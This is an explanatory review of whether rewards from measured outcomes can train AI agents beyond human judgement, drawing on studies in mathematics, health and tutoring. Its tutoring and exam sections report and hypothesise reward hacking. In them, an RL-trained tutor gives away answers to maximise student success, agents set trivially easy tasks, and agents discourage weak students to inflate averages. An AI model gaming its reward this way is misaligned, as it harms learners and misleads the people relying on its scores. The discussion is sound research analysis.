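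One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports gains from training at every value of k. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw the same pattern in programming tasks, where code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

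*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that training only rearranges old abilities. The researchers followed individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some that it had failed in all 256 attempts at the start. It also lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the average hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

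Longer training may help too. Supporters of this view include the researchers behind ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises their side as claiming that unfamiliar tasks and enough training time can lead a model to genuinely new solutions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) agrees that prolonged training can help a model solve problems it initially struggles with, but finds that it can also make the model forget how to solve easier ones.

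Other researchers have studied whether models learn to combine skills they already have. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that reinforcement learning helped models to handle unfamiliar cases in ways that pass@k does not reveal. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to nest string operations inside one another. Even when a model already knows each step, the ability to combine the steps may be new.

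Evidence for the opposing view has also grown. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that weights change along nearly straight lines during training, and concludes that current methods mostly strengthen kinds of reasoning that were dominant early on. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

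Some of this disagreement is about the word "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking the starting model could already produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average. A test with 256 attempts will miss that ability 88% of the time, but a training run with many thousands of attempts will probably find a correct solution and reinforce it. It makes little practical difference whether the result is called a new ability or a strengthened old one.

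Whether the model ever produces a correct solution during training matters more. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with artificial tasks and three small language models. Some models could reliably carry out every individual step but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest number of worked examples, they produced a few, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in standard training, where the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward to learn from, and proposes a curriculum as the remedy.

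These models ran into the exploration limit even though no person graded their answers. Go avoids this limit because every game has a winner, so even two copies of a program playing at random produce a win to learn from. An opponent of equal strength keeps the games informative as the program improves. A language model that fails a hard problem 16 times has no success to learn from. AlphaProof's self-generated variations help by giving it related problems that it is more likely to solve.

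### Finding new mathematics without retraining

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, avoids the difficulty by searching for a solution to one problem at a time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network puzzle, in which 50 points must be joined by as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. AlphaEvolve works on programs that build the network or search for it, whereas a simpler approach would start from a random network and keep any small change that improved the score.

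A user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, code that runs a program and scores its output. A language model writes altered versions of the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the next round builds on the best. In the mode the mathematicians used most, each program was itself a search method with a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One compute-heavy request to the language model could therefore start a search that used little compute to go through millions of candidates.

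This process improves the collection of programs without changing the language model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries without training on the target problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) points out that the process still has the form of a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program is the situation, edits are the actions and the evaluator's score is the reward.

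Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. In one case it found a general construction, a second AI system proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Two other constructions inspired new papers by Tao. The researchers say that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. AlphaEvolve failed to reach the best known result on some problems, and it tends to perform poorly when the score doesn't rise smoothly towards a good solution.

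On an easy problem, a much cheaper language model still beat the published record for a total cost of a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many requests. On a harder problem, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety.

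These results count against the broad claim that a system trained on human knowledge cannot go beyond it. The language models had learned from human writing, yet they found constructions that no one had published when an evaluator sorted their suggestions. The results also support Silver and Sutton's view that discovery needs a test outside human opinion. But here the test was used to select among a fixed model's ideas, and there was no need to train a new policy on its scores.

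People did much of the work of turning each problem into a score. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The accounts may differ because the problems were different. Some mathematical aims translate directly into a number, but for others a program can score well without being what the mathematician wanted.

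### How much of the success came from the reward?

None of these projects changed only the reward, so AlphaGo Zero's search and AlphaProof's large supply of problems may explain some of their success. Go would allow a cleaner test. Two identical copies of a network could train with the same search, exploration and amount of computing. One would learn from professionals' opinions of its moves, or from a network trained to predict those opinions, and the other from wins and losses. If the first copy stopped improving at about the level of its raters, that would be strong evidence for the narrow claim. If it kept improving well beyond them, the search and the volume of practice would explain more of the success. Move 37 suggests that the raters would sometimes mark down good moves, but it gives little evidence of how often, or of whether they would change their minds as the games went on.

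The result would also depend on how exact the score is and how much time or money it takes to produce. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, and a proof checker always gives the same answer for the same proof. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear and low-noise evaluators. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days. If each result had required one patient to follow a sleep plan for a month, 4.9 million results would have taken about 400,000 years of patients' time.

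## Would measured health outcomes train a better health agent?

Silver and Sutton would reward a health assistant based on its user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels rather than on a doctor's opinion of its advice. Whether that would train a better assistant depends on how well experts can predict what will help people and how closely those measurements track people's health. Researchers have compared experts' predictions about exercise with the results of a very large experiment.

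### Predicting what gets people to the gym

Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published the experiment in 2021 and called it a *megastudy* because it tested 53 programmes on the same population at once. According to *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise* (Kish, 2021), they randomly assigned 61,293 members of the American chain 24 Hour Fitness to one of the programmes or to a control group for 28 days. The gyms recorded who came in. According to Penn Today, the simplest programme asked people to plan their workouts, texted them a reminder half an hour before each one, and paid them points worth about 22 cents per visit.

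People in the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week on average. Twenty-four of the programmes significantly increased visits, by 0.14 to 0.40 a week, or 9% to 27%. The most successful one paid people an extra 9 cents for returning after missing a planned workout. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

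The researchers also asked outsiders to predict the results. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed the forecasts of 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies. The practitioners expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. They significantly overestimated the effect of all 53 programmes, and predicting no effect for any of them would have been much more accurate.

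Overestimates would do little harm in training if forecasters still ranked the programmes correctly. They apparently got the ranking wrong too, but *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) argues that this part of the study was too weak to show much. Each forecaster saw only three programmes, and each programme got just five predictions from practitioners, nine from public health academics and 17 from lay people. The table shows the four programmes that told people how many Americans exercise, with all figures in extra visits per week.

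| What people were told | Measured effect | Practitioners' forecast | Academics' forecast | Lay people's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many exercise, and the number is rising | 0.345 | 2.18 | 3.10 | 3.94 |
| Few exercise | 0.193 | 2.68 | 3.29 | 3.72 |
| Few exercise, but the number is rising | 0.052 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.27 |
| Many exercise | −0.030 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 3.41 |

The practitioners ranked the best of these programmes last and the lay people ranked it first, but with so few forecasts either result could be luck. The measured effects are uncertain too. Collins calculates that the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 visits between two programmes, while the gap between the best and worst of all 53 was only about 0.43. An agent rewarded for gym visits would have the same trouble distinguishing the programmes. The number of participants needed grows with the inverse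 square of the difference, so reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 visits would take more than 40,000 participants per programme, about 41 times as many as in the study.

A later megastudy tested forecasters more fairly. It tried 22 text messages about flu vaccination on nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers, and forecasters predicted the vaccination rate for each message. Collins reports that lay people's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, while those of the scientists who had designed the messages had no correlation. Neither group predicted that the best message would be the one telling people a vaccine was "waiting for you". This is some evidence for Silver and Sutton's narrow claim, because experts failed to identify the most effective message. But the differences between messages were small, so an agent that followed the lay people's ranking would have done almost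 as well. Duckworth and Milkman also warn, in *A guide to megastudies* (2022), that the top message's measured effect is probably too high, because the best result among many is usually partly due to luck.

### Doctors' marks and patients' recoveries

Medical advice is harder to measure than gym attendance, so developers often rely on doctors' judgements instead. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical language models, contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, depending on whether meeting it makes an answer better or worse (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the answer meets. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes the scoring as compensatory, meaning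 an answer can make up for a serious omission with points from other criteria.

These scores are prejudgements, and *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) notes that developers now use rubrics as rewards too. How much this would limit an agent depends on where the criteria come from. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link to the medical evidence. *Position* (2026) checked the 1,135 criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, against authoritative guidelines. After removing 150 criteria about matters such as formatting, it found that the guidelines supported 89% of the rest, or a more cautious 86% after allowing for errors in its own checking. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria.

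A rubric based on guidelines therefore passes on what earlier trials found, and an agent trained on it could learn to give better advice than many doctors. But if a new treatment were better than the one in the guideline, the agent would earn no credit for recommending it and might lose points.

Researchers have compared ratings by doctors with patients' outcomes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-authored it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical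 decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a follow-up randomised trial in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients.

| Who or what judged the care | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from the notes | 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Not reported |
| Doctors or other experts, from the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high; of an appropriate treatment plan, 1.71 times |
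| Follow-up of patients | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without; not a significant difference | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; not a significant difference |

In the earlier study, the language model's assessment showed a larger benefit than the doctors' assessment did. In both studies, experts saw a clear improvement that the researchers could not detect in the patients.

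The experts may still have been right. Very few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and clinicians often ignored the tool. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, and experts rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57%. The trial's estimate of the tool's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit remains possible.

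Neither study trained an agent, but both suggest what training on outcomes would involve. If treatment fails for one patient in fifty, an agent rewarded for avoiding failure gets the same reward 49 times out of 50, whether its advice was excellent or mediocre. A doctor who reads the notes can tell excellent advice from mediocre advice right away. Her opinion may be biased, but it gives the agent far more information per patient than the outcome does.

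### Learning from footsteps and toothbrushes

Outcomes are easier to learn from when they happen often and soon after the agent acts. Two research projects have used such outcomes as rewards to decide when a phone should encourage healthy behaviour. HeartSteps encourages people to walk, and Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The details below come from *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) for HeartSteps and *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) for Oralytics.

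| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Situation (state) | May include time of day, location, weather, recent activity and use of the app | Recent brushing and use of the app |
| Action | Send a walking suggestion, or don't | Send a prompt an hour before the usual morning or evening brushing, or don't |
| Reward | May combine later step count, feelings about exercise and use of the app | Based on brushing, measured by sensors in the toothbrush |

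The designers dealt with *delay* by rewarding behaviour that follows soon after a prompt, instead of waiting years to see whether the prompt prevented a heart attack or saved a tooth.

Noise is a bigger problem, because someone may walk more on a given day for many reasons besides a message. The Oralytics trial allowed 140 decisions per person over 70 days, or about 11,000 across its 79 participants. Both teams therefore used data from earlier studies. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) used a 42-day study of 37 inactive adults to choose which information the agent should consider and to set its starting estimates, which the agent then updated with new data. It also used the earlier data to build a simulator for testing the algorithm. For Oralytics, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) used 28 days of brushing records from 32 people. None of them had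 received prompts, so the records couldn't show how people respond to reminders.

Users also tire of prompts. A message that works today can make tomorrow's less effective, and a person who gets too many may abandon the app. HeartSteps therefore can't send a suggestion whenever it might learn something from doing so. Oralytics varies its messages so that a user is very unlikely to see the same one twice. They include feedback on brushing, educational facts and chances to win a gift for oneself or a charity.

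The main Oralytics trial, which ended in July 2024, gave the app to everyone. Without a control group, it could not measure how much the prompts improved brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial planned to begin in spring 2025. The participants, technology and messages in HeartSteps changed over its four deployments, so what the agent learned in one may not hold in the next.

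Both projects show that an agent can learn from measured behaviour in daily life. But neither is a strong test of Silver and Sutton's argument, because people wrote the messages and the agents mainly decided when to send them. Such an agent might find surprisingly good times to send a reminder, but it could not discover a new way to get people to exercise.

### What past records leave out

Hospitals and fitness trackers already hold far more data than an app trial can collect, so developers might train an agent on past records instead. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses months of step counts and repeated health measurements to learn how a person should spread their walking over time. It compares its method with others in simulations.

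The best-known medical example is the "AI Clinician" of 2018, which learned from the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommended doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. Critics objected that doctors treat sicker patients differently, so a treatment can look harmful in the records because of who received it. Suppose that a hospital has treated 200 patients with either a high or a low dose of a drug:

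| Patients | Deaths on the high dose | Deaths on the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The high dose is better for both groups, but an agent that looked only at the totals would recommend the low dose to everyone. This problem is called *confounding*. If the records show how ill each patient was, the agent can correct for it by comparing patients who were equally ill. But suppose the doctor chose the dose because the patient looked grey and confused, and she never wrote that down. The agent can't correct for that, and more records from the same hospital would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

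The same thing can happen with step counts. An illness can make someone walk less and also worsen their blood tests, which makes walking look more beneficial than it is. Missing data can also mislead. Duckworth and Milkman prefer gym entries to step counts because people who have lost motivation may not bother to sync their pedometers, and others may fake their steps.

Even the Penda trial's results needed some correction. Treatment failed slightly more often in the group with the tool, but one clinic had contributed 24 patients to the control group and 329 to the group with the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool, though the difference was still not statistically significant.

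Random assignment prevents most confounding because the treatment no longer depends on how ill the patient is. An agent like HeartSteps also has an advantage over one that learns from doctors' records. It uses stored information to choose when to send each message, so its designers know everything that influenced the choice. But the agent has to act on real people to get that advantage.

### When a better reading means a worse outcome

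Resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity matter to a health assistant mainly because they help predict how long and how well people will live. Medical researchers call a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about a *surrogate endpoint*. Surrogate endpoints are a kind of proxy, and relying on one has had disastrous results in medicine.

People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, randomly assigned such patients to the drugs or to a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who took the placebo.

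A treatment's total effect on deaths is the sum of two parts:

effect on deaths = effect through the surrogate + effect by every other route

Suppose suppressing irregular beats prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, while the drug's other effects on the heart cause 30. The surrogate, a regular heartbeat, improves in every patient, but 20 more people die per 1,000. Suppressing the irregular beats may also prevent no deaths, if they are only a sign of a damaged heart and do no harm themselves. In either case, an agent rewarded for regular heartbeats would learn to prescribe the drug.

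CAST is also a case of bad prejudgement, because the doctors had reasoned the same way as this imaginary agent and would have rated it highly for prescribing the drugs. Replacing their ratings with heart monitor readings would not have helped. Researchers discovered the mistake only when they counted deaths in a randomised trial.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need randomised trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome, and show that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome by a predictable amount. Showing that people with better readings live longer isn't enough. Ideally, the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Evidence from one type of drug may not apply to another, since a new drug can have new side effects.

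The surrogate has been validated, at best, for the treatments in past trials, so it is least reliable for the new strategies the agent is supposed to find. Combining several signals, as Silver and Sutton suggest, helps if a treatment's harm shows up in one of them. For example, a beta blocker lowers resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, but a drop in activity might reveal that the user feels tired. A rare heart problem, however, might not affect any of the signals until it was too late.

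### How much trial and error patients can bear

An agent can lose a million games of Go without hurting anyone, but one that learns from health outcomes could harm patients, so they have to agree to take part. Agweyu and colleagues got written consent from patients or their guardians and from the clinical officers, and excluded emergencies and adults who were too impaired to consent. The results of such a trial may therefore not apply to some of the people who most need help. Even with consent, some treatments would be unacceptable, so someone has to decide which ones the agent may try, and that decision is a prejudgement.

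*Rare harms* are hard to detect by experiment. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In the Penda trial, independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among its 4,693 patients, so a harm that affects one patient in 1,600 could have gone unnoticed. Simulations based on the trial's early results suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

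Some outcomes also take years to appear. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that even their 14 days may have been too short to capture some benefits. If a treatment prevents heart attacks a decade later, an agent's designers would be tempted to reward a surrogate measure instead of waiting.

The later bedtime avoids most of these difficulties. It costs little and carries little risk for most people, and the man who wakes at four would know within a few weeks whether he was sleeping better. He could try it in randomly chosen weeks and keep his old bedtime in the others, and the assistant could learn from the difference in his sleep.

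## Would exam results train a better teaching agent?

In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks an agent for help learning Spanish, and the agent's reward is the user's results in Spanish exams. Exam results avoid some of the difficulties of health outcomes, because they arrive within months rather than decades and a bad lesson does less damage than a bad drug. The reward could instead come from asking learners whether a lesson helped them, or asking teachers whether it looks like good teaching.

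### Feeling that you have learned

Learners can badly misjudge their own progress. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In week 12 of the course, they randomly split the students between two rooms for two class meetings. In the class on static equilibrium, students in one room listened to a polished lecture, while those in the other tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the class on fluids, so each of the 149 students experienced both. Both rooms used the same slides and handouts. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had never seen the course materials.

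Students scored 0.46 standard deviations (SD) higher on the test after the active class, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. The researchers think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning poorly.

Given these two methods, an agent rewarded by the students' ratings would learn to lecture. The students gave their ratings after sitting through the class, so by the timing test these were grounded human feedback rather than prejudgements, like someone reporting a headache. But people feel a headache directly, and they can't feel whether they could solve a problem they haven't tried. In these physics classes, using users' satisfaction to correct the reward over time, as Silver and Sutton suggest, would have moved the agent away from the method that taught more.

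Not all students misjudge active teaching in this way. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a milder version of the pattern. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that these students, who already had degrees and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning.

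### Practice scores that pointed the wrong way

Replacing ratings with scores helps only if they are the right scores. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students access to GPT-4 while they practised. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which had prompts designed to protect their learning. The researchers then tested the students again without the chatbots. The table compares both groups with students who never had a chatbot.

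| Version | Grades in practice, with the chatbot | Grades afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which reports a new experiment and surveys earlier ones, gives the effect on the unaided exam as −0.19 SD for GPT Base and −0.01 SD for GPT Tutor.

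Practice grades are grounded rewards, since they measure what happened after the chatbot gave its help. An agent rewarded by practice grades would choose GPT Tutor over GPT Base, and students would come to little harm. But the same reward wrongly ranks GPT Base above having no chatbot at all, and it gives a tutor no reason to stop helping before it has done all the work. GPT Tutor's students were protected by prompts that people had written in advance, based on their views about good teaching, so in this case prejudgement improved on what the practice grades alone would have encouraged.

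### A reward from a simulated student

Training a tutor by reinforcement learning takes many thousands of lessons, so researchers have mostly used language models to play the students. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters in this way, using 10,000 mathematics problems with known numerical answers. For each problem, training works as follows:

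1. The tutor holds eight separate conversations with the simulated student, each up to 16 turns long.
2. After each conversation, the student model answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is s.
3. Another language model reads the conversation and judges whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. It makes each judgement twice. If all four verdicts are favourable, p is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
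4. The conversation earns a reward that combines the two, apart from a separate reward for following the required format:

reward = s − λ(1 − p)

5. Training compares the eight rewards with one another, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's answers, and makes the tutor's turns in the better conversations more likely.

λ sets the penalty for bad teaching. Suppose the student succeeds 95% of the time when the tutor states the answer and 50% of the time when it gives hints. With λ = 0, the tutor earns a reward of 0.95 for stating the answer and 0.50 for hinting. With λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns only 0.20, so hinting earns more. Stating the answer earns more than hinting whenever it raises the student's success rate by more than λ.

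The table shows results on 500 new problems. The last column gives teaching-quality scores from a separate model that was not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer | Teaching-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
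| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

When the reward depended only on the student's answers, the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine conversations out of ten. The penalty mostly prevented this, but less completely than the formula implies. With λ = 1, a tutor that gives away the answer can never receive a higher reward than one whose conversation passes, yet the tutor trained with that value still gave it away 18.4% of the time. Training may have been too short to remove the behaviour. The researchers also used a different AI judge to count these cases, and it may have been stricter.

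LearnLM, in the last row, is Google's tutoring version of its Gemini models. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say its development relied on human-collected data and preference judgements, so it is the closest here to a tutor trained by RLHF. It scored highest for teaching quality but did the least to raise the student's success rate. This looks like the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe, because the tutor seems to follow approved teaching methods so closely that its student gets too little help.

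But the simulated student doesn't learn, because its weights stay fixed. It answers the same problem with the whole conversation still in front of it, so the success rate measures whether the conversation contains enough to solve the problem. LearnLM may withhold help that would be useless to a real pupil a week later, or it may withhold too much, and we can't tell which from this experiment. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a classroom trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools, but the trial didn't test LearnLM alone, because 17 expert tutors supervised it and took responsibility for everything it sent.

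In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) scored single remarks by the tutor instead of whole conversations. Half of each remark's score was the probability, according to a model of students, that the student's next reply would be correct. The other half was GPT-4o's mark for teaching quality. They trained a small model to prefer higher-scoring remarks, which raised the predicted chance of a correct reply to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. The small model and GPT-4o received nearly the same mark for teaching quality.

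The trained tutor did this mainly by setting smaller tasks. When a student made a mistake about the profit on some strawberries, GPT-4o asked for the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for half of $50. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor could also raise this score by asking questions so easy that the student learns nothing. Scarlatos and colleagues report that most of the trained tutor's tasks were harder than simple arithmetic.

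They also asked two university students to rank remarks by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. On average, the students ranked the trained tutor's remarks highest, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 with each other. A reward based on such predictions would therefore be very noisy. This doesn't prove that people are bad at predicting what will help a student, because many of the remarks were nearly tied according to the student model.

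Both experiments still had prejudgement in the reward, because they also needed a model to mark the teaching. *PEARL* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward as well. It uses simulated students who differ in knowledge and ability to learn, and a reward model that scores the soundness of the instruction and the support the student receives.

### Experts' rankings and students' gains

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) worked with real students to collect both expert judgements and exam results. They tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Each person took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test with new questions. Compared with the videos, AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points, or between one and a half and two extra correct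 answers out of 27. Human tutoring did about equally well overall, although the study could not establish this for the verbal questions alone.

In a separate study, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. Their preferences put most of the models in a clear order. Yet some models with low scores for teaching quality produced gains similar to those from human tutors.

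This could mean that the experts valued things that don't help students, but the exam was too imprecise to establish that. Students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each AI tutor taught roughly 170 sessions. Two equally good tutors could therefore easily differ by 3 points through luck, which is half the effect of tutoring. As with the clinics in Nairobi, the experts provide much more information per case than the outcomes do, but it is unclear how much of that information is about what helps students.

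The exam results did point to something that an expert reading a lesson plan would miss. In the mathematics sessions, tutors that replied faster got more messages from students. Students who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those students improved more. The researchers did not vary the speed of replies, so the link may not be causal, and it was absent in the verbal sessions. But if faster replies do help, a reward based on exam results could teach an agent to answer quickly even if no expert had thought to ask for it.

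### What happened in classrooms

Three recent trials measured learning over longer periods or in ordinary courses.

| Trial | Comparison | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) | University classes with AI tools designed by their instructors, and classes without | +0.32 SD |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) | Medly, an AI tutor for science exams taken at 16, and ordinary revision | +0.33 SD |
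| Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* | An algorithm that chose practice problems, and a fixed sequence from easy to hard | +0.15 SD |

The university trial used assessments that students could not complete with AI, mostly supervised exams on paper. Its estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The Medly trial lost 31% of its students before the final test, with more lost from the group without Medly, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect who stayed.

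Only the trial by Chung and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning method. It ran for five months in ten high schools in Taipei, where students were learning to program in Python, and the analysis covered 770 of them. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot, but for half of them an algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem. The algorithm continually estimated how much the student knew, how fast they learned and how far they could get. Before each problem, it simulated many possible sequences, found the one with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in that sequence. It then updated its estimates, using a language model to count the student's serious attempts and judge the quality of their conversation with the chatbot.

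Students took the final exam in person, without digital devices. The gain came from beginners, who scored 0.22 SD higher, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues say this fits earlier findings that adaptive systems often help less experienced learners most, citing a 2019 review by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill. Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but those with the algorithm spent longer on them, and this extra time seems to account for nearly all of the gain.

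Relatively few experiments fairly compare adaptive problem selection with a sensible fixed sequence. Chung and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments on adaptive selection and found that most either changed several things at once or compared the algorithm with a weak alternative. Their own result is good evidence that an algorithm can beat standard practice by a modest amount. But it is only indirect evidence for Silver and Sutton's view, because the algorithm aimed at its own estimate of what students knew, and the exam was used only to test the algorithm.

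### Which test, and how long to wait

An agent rewarded by exam results would learn to neglect what the exam leaves out. Northcutt and colleagues hid the final test from their AI tutors and told them not to guess what was in it, to prevent reward hacking. That works for a single trial, but an agent trained on thousands of exam results can learn what is tested without seeing the questions. If the Spanish exam is written, lessons with more grammar and less conversation will earn higher rewards, and the agent will come to favour them even if the learner wants to talk to her neighbours in Madrid. The reward also depends on who sits the exam. An agent rewarded by the average score of those who finish the course could raise it by discouraging struggling students from finishing.

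A better test can reduce some of these problems, but it usually takes longer. An *immediate test* comes straight after the lesson. A *delayed test* comes weeks or months later, when students have had time to forget. A *transfer test* asks students to use what they learned on a different kind of problem.

| Measure | Wait for the result | What the evidence supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
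| Success with the tutor's help | None | Measuring help with the task in hand, as in Bastani and colleagues' practice sessions and the simulated students | Whether the student can do anything alone |
| Immediate unaided test | An hour or two | Comparing methods of teaching a single lesson, as in the Harvard classes and *StudentBench* | Forgetting |
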